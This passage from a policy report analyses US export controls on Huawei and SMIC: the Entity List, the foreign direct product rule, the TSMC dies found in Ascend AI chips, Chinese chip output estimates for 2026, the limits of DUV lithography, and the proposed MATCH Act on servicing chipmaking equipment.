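BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. It cited a New York indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran and deceiving banks and investigators about it. Huawei denied the charges. According to the Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS included affiliates in 26 countries and territories because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the listing. Applications to sell to Huawei faced a presumption of denial, but the restriction did not cover affiliates that BIS had not named, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019). BIS added another 46 affiliates in August.

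Huawei then formally needed a licence for nearly everything ZTE had lost access to a year earlier. But it kept producing, and its revenue rose by 19% in 2019. One reason is that a listed company may keep using the American parts it already owns, which the denial order had forbidden ZTE to do. Huawei had seen what happened to ZTE and had built up its inventories, which stood at about 167 billion yuan at the end of 2019, roughly 70% more than a year before.

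Huawei also kept buying from American suppliers. Many American chip companies manufacture in Asia, and chips made there often contained too little controlled American content to fall under the EAR. Micron and Intel stopped deliveries in May 2019, reviewed the rules, and resumed some within weeks. Huawei said it bought $18.7 billion worth of goods from American suppliers in 2019, up from $11 billion in 2018.

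BIS eased the restrictions further with a temporary general licence, which it issued within days and repeatedly extended until August 2020. The licence covered support for networks and phones already in use, such as spare parts and security updates, but not parts for new models. According to BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the aim was to give customers time to find other suppliers. Rural telephone companies in the United States were among those that depended on Huawei equipment. ZTE had received a similar permission only in the last days of its ban.

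Huawei's most damaging loss in 2019 was the right to license Google's apps for new phones. Few buyers in Europe wanted an Android phone without them, but Chinese buyers, who did not use Google's apps anyway, made up for the lost sales. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, more than in any previous year.

### How BIS reached TSMC

In early 2020 TSMC could still make Kirin processors for Huawei without a US license, even though it used American machines. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) lists the three conditions of the foreign direct product rule in its old form: the kind of American technology used, the classification of the finished product, and the country it was going to. The rule covered products sensitive enough for national security controls, which did not include phone processors.

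On 15 May 2020 BIS added a version of the rule for Huawei that dropped the tests on product and country. It depended instead on whether the seller knew that the goods were going to a company marked "footnote 1" on the Entity List, and BIS gave Huawei and its listed affiliates that mark. The new version covered Huawei's chip designs if Huawei had made them with specified American software. It also covered chips that a foreign factory made to a Huawei design, if essential equipment in the factory was a product of American technology. Test equipment counted too, so a foundry could not escape the rule by replacing one or two American machines.

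Chips already in production on 15 May could still go to Huawei until midnight on 14 September. TSMC, which earned about 14% of its 2019 revenue from Huawei, took no new orders from the company after the announcement and said in July that it would ship nothing to Huawei after the deadline.

The May version applied only to chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy standard processors from MediaTek of Taiwan, and it began ordering them. BIS removed that condition on 17 August. Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology Abroad* (2020) explains that this greatly widened the range of foreign goods under the rule. From then on, the rule applied if Huawei was a party to the sale in any role, or if the chip would end up in something that Huawei made or ordered.

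| Chip made abroad with American tools, for Huawei | Early 2020 | From 15 May | From 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor designed by Huawei, made by TSMC | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Standard phone processor designed by MediaTek | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Standard memory chip from Samsung | No licence | No licence | Licence |

The same August rule ended the temporary licence, apart from a narrow permission for security fixes. It also listed 38 more affiliates, 22 of them cloud computing units in places from Guiyang to Chile. A foundry still needs a licence only if it knows, or has reason to know, that Huawei is behind an order, a weakness that mattered later.

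### What Huawei lost

In the second quarter of 2020, Huawei sold more smartphones than any other company for the first time. It shipped about 189 million in all of 2020, according to market researchers, and about 35 million in 2021.

Part of that fall came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. More than 30 dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen bought it together. Reuters put the price at about 100 billion yuan. Huawei said it was selling because it could no longer get the parts it needed, and that the sale would keep Honor's dealers and suppliers in business. Honor had been shipping more than 70 million phones a year, so the sale explains less than half of the drop. Once independent, Honor could soon buy Qualcomm chips and use Google's apps again, which is good evidence that the controls caused Huawei's trouble.

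Huawei's annual reports show the effect on the whole company, in billions of yuan.

| Year | Revenue | Research spending | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 131.7 | 15% |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 141.9 | 16% |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 142.7 | 22% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 161.5 | 25% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 164.7 | 23% |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 179.7 | 21% |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, with nearly all of the decline in phones and other consumer goods. It still reported a record profit that year, mainly because it had sold Honor and its Intel-based server business. Despite the lost revenue, Huawei spent slightly more on research in 2021 than in 2020, and it has increased that spending every year since. Few listed companies could have done this, but Huawei is owned by its employees, has large cash reserves and gets support from the state.

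The cutoff was never total. BIS would license parts for 4G phones but not for 5G phones. According to documents Congress released in 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, though the suppliers may not have delivered everything approved. Qualcomm sold Huawei 4G processors until BIS revoked its licence in May 2024.

By 2023 Huawei was less dependent on foreign chip factories. On 29 August, while the US Commerce Secretary was visiting China, it began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a new Kirin processor, without advance notice. The Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process, a class of technology TSMC had introduced in 2018. SMIC used older DUV machines, which raised the cost. Huawei's phone shipments in China recovered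 to about 46 million in 2024, but it has not regained its former sales abroad.

### Ascend, and the dies that TSMC made

Huawei launched its Ascend line of AI chips in 2018, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia’s Void in China* (2025). TSMC made the first large one, the Ascend 910, until September 2020. Its successors are the 910B and the 910C, which has two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in one package, with memory beside them. Huawei presented both successors as Chinese chips, and most observers assumed that SMIC made them.

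In October 2024 TechInsights opened a 910B and found a TSMC die. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and introduced the presumption against advanced chips from unapproved designers. A year after the first find, TechInsights also identified TSMC dies in the newer 910C, together with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a letter by the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025).

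These physical findings are solid, since a die carries marks and structures that show who made it, but the size of the order is an estimate. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported more than two million dies in early 2025, citing government officials. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a figure of more than 2.9 million. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers. Divided among 2.9 million dies, that is about $170 per die, a small fraction of the price of a finished AI chip.

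Much less is known about who was responsible. Sophgo also designed its own chips, so Epoch AI's description of it as a shell company is too simple. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, so by its account a customer misled it. The House letter credits the Commerce Department with holding TSMC accountable, but the news report it cites said only that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

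Huawei's output of Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 is poor evidence of China's own manufacturing capacity, because TSMC's dies alone could have covered all of it, even with generous allowance for waste. By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain roughly two million dies. SMIC may still have made some of them, and Patel and colleagues believe it made many. They also believe that Huawei was still getting processors for data centres and network switches from TSMC through front companies in 2025, but nobody has confirmed this.

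### 384 chips against 72

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs so that they work as one machine. Nvidia's equivalent at the time, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 Blackwell chips. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis published estimates for both systems, with computing power given in petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) on 16-bit numbers.

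| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 times |
| Total speed, petaflops | 300 | 180 | 1.7 times |
| Speed per chip, petaflops | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.3 times |
| High-bandwidth memory, terabytes | 49 | 14 | 3.6 times |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 | 3.9 times |
| Power per petaflop, kilowatts | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 times |

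The Huawei system as a whole is faster than Nvidia's and has far more memory. But Huawei needs about 230 chips, drawing about 335 kilowatts, to match the Nvidia system's 180 petaflops. The extra electricity is tolerable in China, which has plenty of generating capacity, but the extra chips are harder to get because each needs two large dies and eight stacks of memory.

These speeds are theoretical. A 910C should reach nearly 80% of the speed of Nvidia's older H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed only about 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The difference is partly due to Huawei's programming software, which is newer and has more bugs than Nvidia's.

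White House officials concluded in 2025 that CloudMatrix performed as well as the NVL72, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in the House letter, and that conclusion was part of the case for letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, replied that the right measure is all the computing power a country can produce, since a fast system matters little if its maker can build only a few.

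### The Ascend 950 and the output of 2026

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has been in mass production since early 2026. Its memory is slower than the 910C's, and it suits the first stage of answering a query, in which the model processes the input. The 950DT has much faster memory, at 4 terabytes per second, for the second stage, in which the model generates its answer. Epoch AI expected it in the last quarter of 2026.

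The 950 computes more slowly than the chip it replaces, the 910C. It does 1 petaflop on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, compared with about 12,500 for the 910C and 15,830 for Nvidia's H200. Epoch AI attributes the drop to the move from TSMC to SMIC. Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, and smaller dies are more likely to be free of defects on a less mature production line. Unlike the 910C, the 950 can process 8-bit and 4-bit numbers directly, which makes running models cheaper.

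Huawei's Ascend chip output in 2026 will depend mostly on memory supply. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports the company's plan as Bloomberg's sources described it in 2025. The other figures come from outside analysts.

| Source | Estimate for 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's plan, via IEEE ComSoc | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all models | People familiar with the plan |
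| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, without foreign memory | Expected Chinese output of HBM stacks, divided by eight per chip |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025 | 1 million, or 2 million at most | Assumed growth from published estimates for 2025, then doubled |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Adds up the chips that each source of memory can support |

The lowest estimate, from SemiAnalysis, and the latest, from Epoch AI, differ less than they seem to. Of Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips, only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, which is close to the SemiAnalysis forecast. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, which do not need HBM. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models, but ten days after its report Huawei announced the 950PR, which uses it. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers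 supplied. Epoch AI infers the smuggled amount from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls this part speculative. The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, so Epoch AI's total is only partly independent of the company.

China's AI chip output is uncertain even for 2025, a completed year. In June 2025, the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both put Huawei alone at about 800,000.

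News from the autumn of 2026 is consistent with demand for Huawei's chips exceeding supply. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with three at TSMC for similar technology.

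### A rival that the controls created?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Huawei its market. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and would have kept buying them. When they could no longer get the best ones, they had to use Ascend, report its faults and adapt their software to it, which is the help a new chip most needs and rarely gets. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had shipped more than 1,000 of its large linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), but it did not say how many chips each contained. Later that month one of its chairmen, Eric Xu, said that Ascend now outsold Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim is plausible, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put his company's share there at zero. That June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten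 grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported a forecast that the two firms would dominate the country's AI server market.

None of this shows that the controls made Huawei's chips better. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that US controls correlate with faster chip production in China, not that they caused it. Huawei had launched its Ascend chips a year before the US added the company to the Entity List, and Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry since 2014.

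The evidence favours the view that Huawei is far behind Nvidia in both chip quality and volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the favourable end of the uncertainty range. White House officials had worked with estimates that Huawei would make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, while Epoch AI expects 430,000. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the United States exaggerated his company's achievements and that Huawei's chips were a generation behind.

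Forecasts of a widening gap may be somewhat too pessimistic about Huawei. Epoch AI and the Council on Foreign Relations expected Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about seventeen times in 2027, and the council assumed that the next Ascend, the 960, would not appear until the end of that year. Huawei now plans to launch a first version in the first quarter. If it doubles the speed of the 950, as promised, the gap to Nvidia's Rubin chip would be about nine times, based on Epoch AI's figures. Huawei also compares better on tasks that depend on memory speed, because the 950DT has half the bandwidth of a B300 at what Epoch AI assumed would be half the price, although that may no longer hold after the recent price increase.

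Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. The limits on Nvidia's sales helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. The loss of TSMC and the later controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how much Huawei can deliver to the customers it gained. Someone can oppose the limits on Nvidia's sales and still accept everything Epoch AI says about the limits on Huawei's supply. Beijing has also enlarged Huawei's market by pressing companies to avoid Nvidia, and that pressure would not end if Washington lifted every restriction.

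### The warning against using Ascend

Huawei's small output of Ascend chips has so far gone mostly to China, but the United States has also tried to keep them out of other countries. On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance on the 910B, the 910C and a planned 910D. In its first announcement, BIS said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within a day or so it replaced this with a milder warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips.

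The guidance's legal argument builds on the 2020 rule. BIS had granted no foundry a licence to make Ascend chips, so it considered them likely products of a violation. General Prohibition Ten, another provision of the EAR, bars anyone from buying, selling, using or servicing an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. By publishing the guidance, BIS made it hard for a company to claim later that it had not known. BIS exempted anyone who obtains a chip only to analyse it, as TechInsights does.

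China's commerce ministry accused the United States of undermining the trade truce agreed in Geneva days before. It warned that anyone who helped carry out the guidance could be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could face penalties whether it used Ascend or refused to. The guidance may also have influenced governments. On 19 May a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later.

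On 30 November 2026 Huawei began renting out clusters of Ascend 950s to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The 2025 guidance does not name the 950, but it extends the same presumption to any Chinese-designed chip above the control thresholds, and the 950's TPP of 8,000 is well above the threshold of 4,800. BIS may now have to decide whether a foreign company that only rents such a chip is "using" it in the sense of General Prohibition Ten.

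## SMIC and the controls on chipmaking equipment

After Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020, it depended on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a partly state-owned foundry in Shanghai, for its phone processors and increasingly for its AI chips. SMIC buys its most advanced machines from a few Dutch, Japanese and American companies, whose governments have withheld a growing range of these machines from it since 2019. These controls reinforce the limits on selling AI chips to China, which would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalent chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists three strategic aims for the October 2022 rules, including preventing China from obtaining or producing alternatives.

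### Why the machines are hard to replace

In an EUV lithography machine, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin per second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine has to steer it with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), each machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts. Some of the hardest parts to make have only one supplier. Zeiss of Germany makes the mirrors, for example, so a Chinese competitor would have to match Zeiss as well as ASML.

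Older DUV machines are simpler, but ASML still ships about 90% of the immersion type, which has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer and prints the finest patterns of any DUV machine. A new machine also has to print thousands of wafers a day for years without drifting out of adjustment, and its maker finds most faults only when customers use it in production.

Lithography machines are also easier to control than chips. A smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase, but a lithography machine fills several lorries. The manufacturer's engineers usually install it and return to maintain it. ASML sells only a few hundred machines a year and knows where they go.

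### Printing lines finer than the light allows

A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The "feature" is the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and the water in an immersion machine raises it above 1. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask that carries the pattern and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Engineers can reduce k1 by improving these, but it cannot go below 0.25 when equal lines and gaps are printed in a single exposure.

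| | DUV immersion | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength, nanometres | 193 | 13.5 |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Wavelength divided by aperture | 143 | 40.9 |
| Smallest feature at k1 = 0.30 | 43 | 12 |
| Smallest feature at k1 = 0.25, the limit | 36 | 10 |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light used in immersion DUV machines, but its patterns are only about 3.5 times finer, because the EUV mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light.

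The name "7-nanometre" is a label for a generation of chip technology, not the size of any feature on the chip. The finest metal lines in TSMC's 7-nanometre process are about 20 nanometres wide, which EUV machines can print in one exposure but DUV machines need several to print. TSMC still made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with DUV machines alone, so SMIC was using an approach that TSMC had already shown to work.

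A factory can get around the limit by exposing the same layer more than once. It prints every other line, etches those into the wafer, and then prints the rest in the gaps. The two exposures have to line up to within a few nanometres, or half the lines are in the wrong place. Alternatively, the factory can coat both sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the original line, which leaves two finer ones. Doing this twice turns one line into four. The film method avoids most of the alignment problem but needs many more deposition and etching steps. It also produces only regular stripes, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

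A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and with DUV the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra step can also ruin chips. If 30 extra steps each spoiled 1% of the chips, 26% would be lost. The next generation is harder still. The finest lines in TSMC's 5-nanometre process are about 14 nanometres wide, and DUV needs quadruple patterning to make them, so TSMC switched to EUV for those layers.

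### From one cancelled machine to the rules of 2024

In 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML for about $120 million, and the Dutch government issued an export licence. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials then lobbied the Dutch government for months. The licence expired in mid-2019, before ASML had shipped the machine, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

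BIS put SMIC on the Entity List on 18 December 2020, citing links to China's military industry, which SMIC denied. The listing was milder than Huawei's because the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and BIS reviewed other applications case by case. Since the same etching machine can often work on both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips, suppliers could argue that very little was uniquely required. The documents that showed $61 billion in licences for Huawei's suppliers also showed nearly $42 billion for SMIC's, all within about six months of the listing.

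On 7 October 2022, in the same package that set the first thresholds for AI chips, BIS began basing licence requirements on what a Chinese factory made, regardless of who owned it. The limit for processors was roughly the 14-nanometre generation, so SMIC's older factories could continue to buy American machines. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when working on a foreign machine that the EAR did not cover. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. BIS substantially tightened the package on 17 October 2023, as CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes.

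The factory test had a practical weakness because advanced and older production lines can stand next to each other, and machines bought for one may work on the other. In 2024 SemiAnalysis described two SMIC buildings in Shanghai that the controls treated as separate factories even though a wafer bridge connected them.

Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement with the United States in January 2023 and then wrote their own rules. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Dutch rules took effect in September but covered only ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines. The Netherlands extended its licensing to two older immersion models in September 2024 and to more inspection and measuring equipment in April 2025.

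In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers, and extended its controls to more kinds of equipment. It also restricted software that could reconfigure DUV machines for multiple exposures. A new foreign direct product rule covered chipmaking machines made abroad for 16 Chinese companies on the list, but BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, the two foreign countries whose machines mattered most.

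### Why Washington needed its allies

American companies lead in several kinds of chipmaking machine, but they do not make the lithography machines that advanced factories use. Tokyo Electron can replace some of the etching and deposition machines that Applied Materials and Lam Research sell. An American ban without allied support would therefore have moved sales to Japan and left out lithography machines, the most important equipment. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* attributes an advantage at nearly every step of advanced chipmaking to the United States and its allies together, not to the United States alone.

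BIS could have tried to restrict ASML's sales to China through the foreign direct product rule, which could cover ASML's machines because they contain American parts, including light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer. The rule worked against TSMC in 2020, but TSMC depends on American machines and Taiwan depends on American military support. The United States has less leverage over ASML because American chipmakers also depend on its machines. Imposing the rule would also have given ASML and the Japanese toolmakers a reason to redesign their products without American parts. The American Enterprise Institute wants much tighter controls but still treats this step as a last resort.

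Washington relied on persuasion to win over the Netherlands and Japan, which CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* says agreed reluctantly. This approach caused delay and left gaps between the three countries' rules. A House committee later found that Dutch and Japanese companies had sold to Chinese firms that American companies could not supply, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*.

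### Buying before the door closed

China's purchases of chipmaking equipment rose from about $19 billion in 2020 to $28 billion in 2022 and nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. In 2024 Chinese firms bought $38 billion worth of equipment from the five largest foreign suppliers, 66% more than in 2022. The House committee found that these purchases were legal. TrendForce (2025) gives the committee's figures for the share of each supplier's revenue that came from China.

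| Supplier | Country | China's share of 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 44% |
| Lam Research | United States | 42% |
| KLA | United States | 41% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 36% |
| Applied Materials | United States | 36% |

ASML's share had been about 14% in 2022. These numbers fit badly with the early claims, collected in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), that Washington's October 2022 rules had "hobbled" China's chip industry or dropped a hammer on it.

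Some of the increase would have happened anyway. China was building many factories for the older chips used in cars and appliances. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill in 2023 because other customers had postponed deliveries. But the timing suggests that buyers were also preparing for restrictions. Governments announced rules months before they took effect, and the older immersion machines did not need a Dutch export licence until September 2024, almost two years after the American rules.

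Those machines matter because they can make 7-nanometre chips. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that ASML shipped 129 relevant immersion machines in 2024 and that about 90 went to China. In theory, each can make at least 2.4 million exposures a year. Ninety machines could therefore make some 217 million exposures a year, enough for about 2.7 million wafers at 80 exposures each. The institute describes this capacity as several million 7-nanometre-class wafers.

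That figure is an upper limit, and SMIC's output is far below it. The calculation assumes that the machines never stop, that all of them make advanced chips and that the factories have enough of every other machine. Many of the machines in fact went to memory makers or to factories for older chips. It still shows that by the end of 2024 China had enough immersion machines to make advanced chips in much larger numbers than SMIC has managed. Limits on new sales therefore came too late to stop SMIC from expanding at 7 nanometres. The Dutch banned EUV sales before any machine had arrived, and that ban has held. It is the main reason SMIC struggles to move beyond 7 nanometres.

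### What SMIC has made without EUV

TechInsights found the first 7-nanometre SMIC chip in 2022, in a Bitcoin-mining machine, a year before Huawei's Mate 60 Pro brought the process to public attention. In December 2025, TechInsights found a chip made with a newer SMIC process in another Huawei phone. This process packs circuits more tightly than SMIC's 7-nanometre one, but much less tightly than the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020, so calling it "5-nanometre" overstates its density.

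Figures for yield, the share of chips that work, are old and come from unnamed sources. The American Enterprise Institute, citing a March 2025 item on the hardware site TechPowerUp, puts SMIC's 5-nanometre yield as low as 20% and its cost 40 to 50% above TSMC's. But in February 2024 the *Financial Times* had reported the same 40 to 50% as the extra price SMIC charged for 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips, not the extra cost of making them. It also put SMIC's yield at less than a third of TSMC's, though yields normally improve with practice. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's Ascend chips had doubled to nearly 40%, but TSMC had made many of those dies, so the improvement may owe little to SMIC.

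SMIC publishes its total capacity but not how much of it is advanced. SemiAnalysis forecast in April 2025 that SMIC's advanced lines would approach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. These reports imply an advanced capacity of at least 50,000 wafers a month in 2026, and perhaps considerably more.

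Huawei's AI chips should need only a fraction of that. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size used in the Ascend 950. At a yield of 20%, the 1.6 million dies Huawei planned for 2026 would take fewer than 5,000 wafers a month, or about 8,000 if every die were as large as the 910C's. Yet in July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. Phone processors explain part of the shortage, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. If the shortage is as bad as reported, though, SMIC probably also has fewer working advanced lines than the forecasts assumed, or gets even fewer good large dies from each wafer.

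SMIC is doing very well commercially. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue was 36.1% higher than a year earlier (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). SMIC had 5.4% of the world foundry market, just behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to TrendForce data in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). In the third quarter, its revenue rose again to a record $3.19 billion, of which 90.8% came from China.

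These results reveal little about advanced chips. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the unexpectedly strong third quarter to AI-related products such as power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. AI servers need many of these, and older factories can make them. The controls brought customers to SMIC that had lost access to TSMC, but SMIC would probably have grown even if it had made no 7-nanometre wafers.

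### Chinese machines

China's toolmakers have improved fastest in etching and deposition, where companies such as Naura and AMEC now supply many domestic factories. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that they outsell KLA in those two fields, but that is a low bar because KLA mainly makes inspection machines. Lithography offers a more useful comparison, with about five Chinese DUV machines a year against ASML's 130.

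SMIC was testing a domestic immersion machine in 2025. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 China had started to produce such machines for limited commercial use. Even a few would give SMIC a domestic supply to start from if ASML's deliveries stopped. But at five a year, China would need 18 years to match the roughly 90 immersion machines it bought from ASML in 2024.

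An EUV machine is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It could produce EUV light but had still not made a working chip by August 2026. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

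The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese. Its output was 15 watts, while ASML's production machines have had sources of about 250 watts or more for years. Each wafer needs a certain amount of light, so with otherwise equal optics a 15-watt source would expose wafers about one-seventeenth as fast as a 250-watt one. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put the prototype three to five years from mass production. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was similarly cautious. A company would still have to combine the source with mirrors, a wafer stage and control software, all of which took ASML and its suppliers decades to develop.

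### Servicing and older machines

In 2026 American policy turned to the machines that earlier rules had not covered. In April the Commerce Department sent letters telling Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to halt certain sales to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. Such letters take effect at once but bind only the companies that receive them. These did not apply to ASML or Tokyo Electron, so, as had happened before, foreign companies could continue selling while American ones had to stop.

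In April 2026 Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the MATCH Act to solve that problem by stopping allied companies from selling or servicing important chipmaking machines in China, including immersion DUV. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the annual defence bill. According to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026), the House and Senate drafts both contain a version of the act. Allies would have 150 days to match the American controls, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. Servicing equipment in Chinese factories would require a licence, foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years. As of 9 December Congress had not voted on the text.

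Unlike limits on sales, the servicing clause affects machines that China already owns. According to the American Enterprise Institute, immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's staff often do it on site. Without ASML's staff, SMIC's output would probably decline over time as parts wore out and alignment got worse. The speed of this decline is hard to predict, because Chinese engineers have already learned to modify ASML's machines and would have a strong incentive to learn to repair them. ASML has told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation.

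Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given the existing rules, and his trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also insisted that allies should agree on export restrictions together, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

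The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The research firm Morningstar estimated €5 billion to €7 billion, against total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, and thought ASML could redirect most of its machines to other buyers because demand is strong. The bill would therefore hurt ASML less than it would have in 2024, when China provided more than a third of its revenue. The Dutch object chiefly to the precedent of Congress deciding what a Dutch company may export.

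## Jinhua, YMTC and CXMT, and the supply of memory for AI chips

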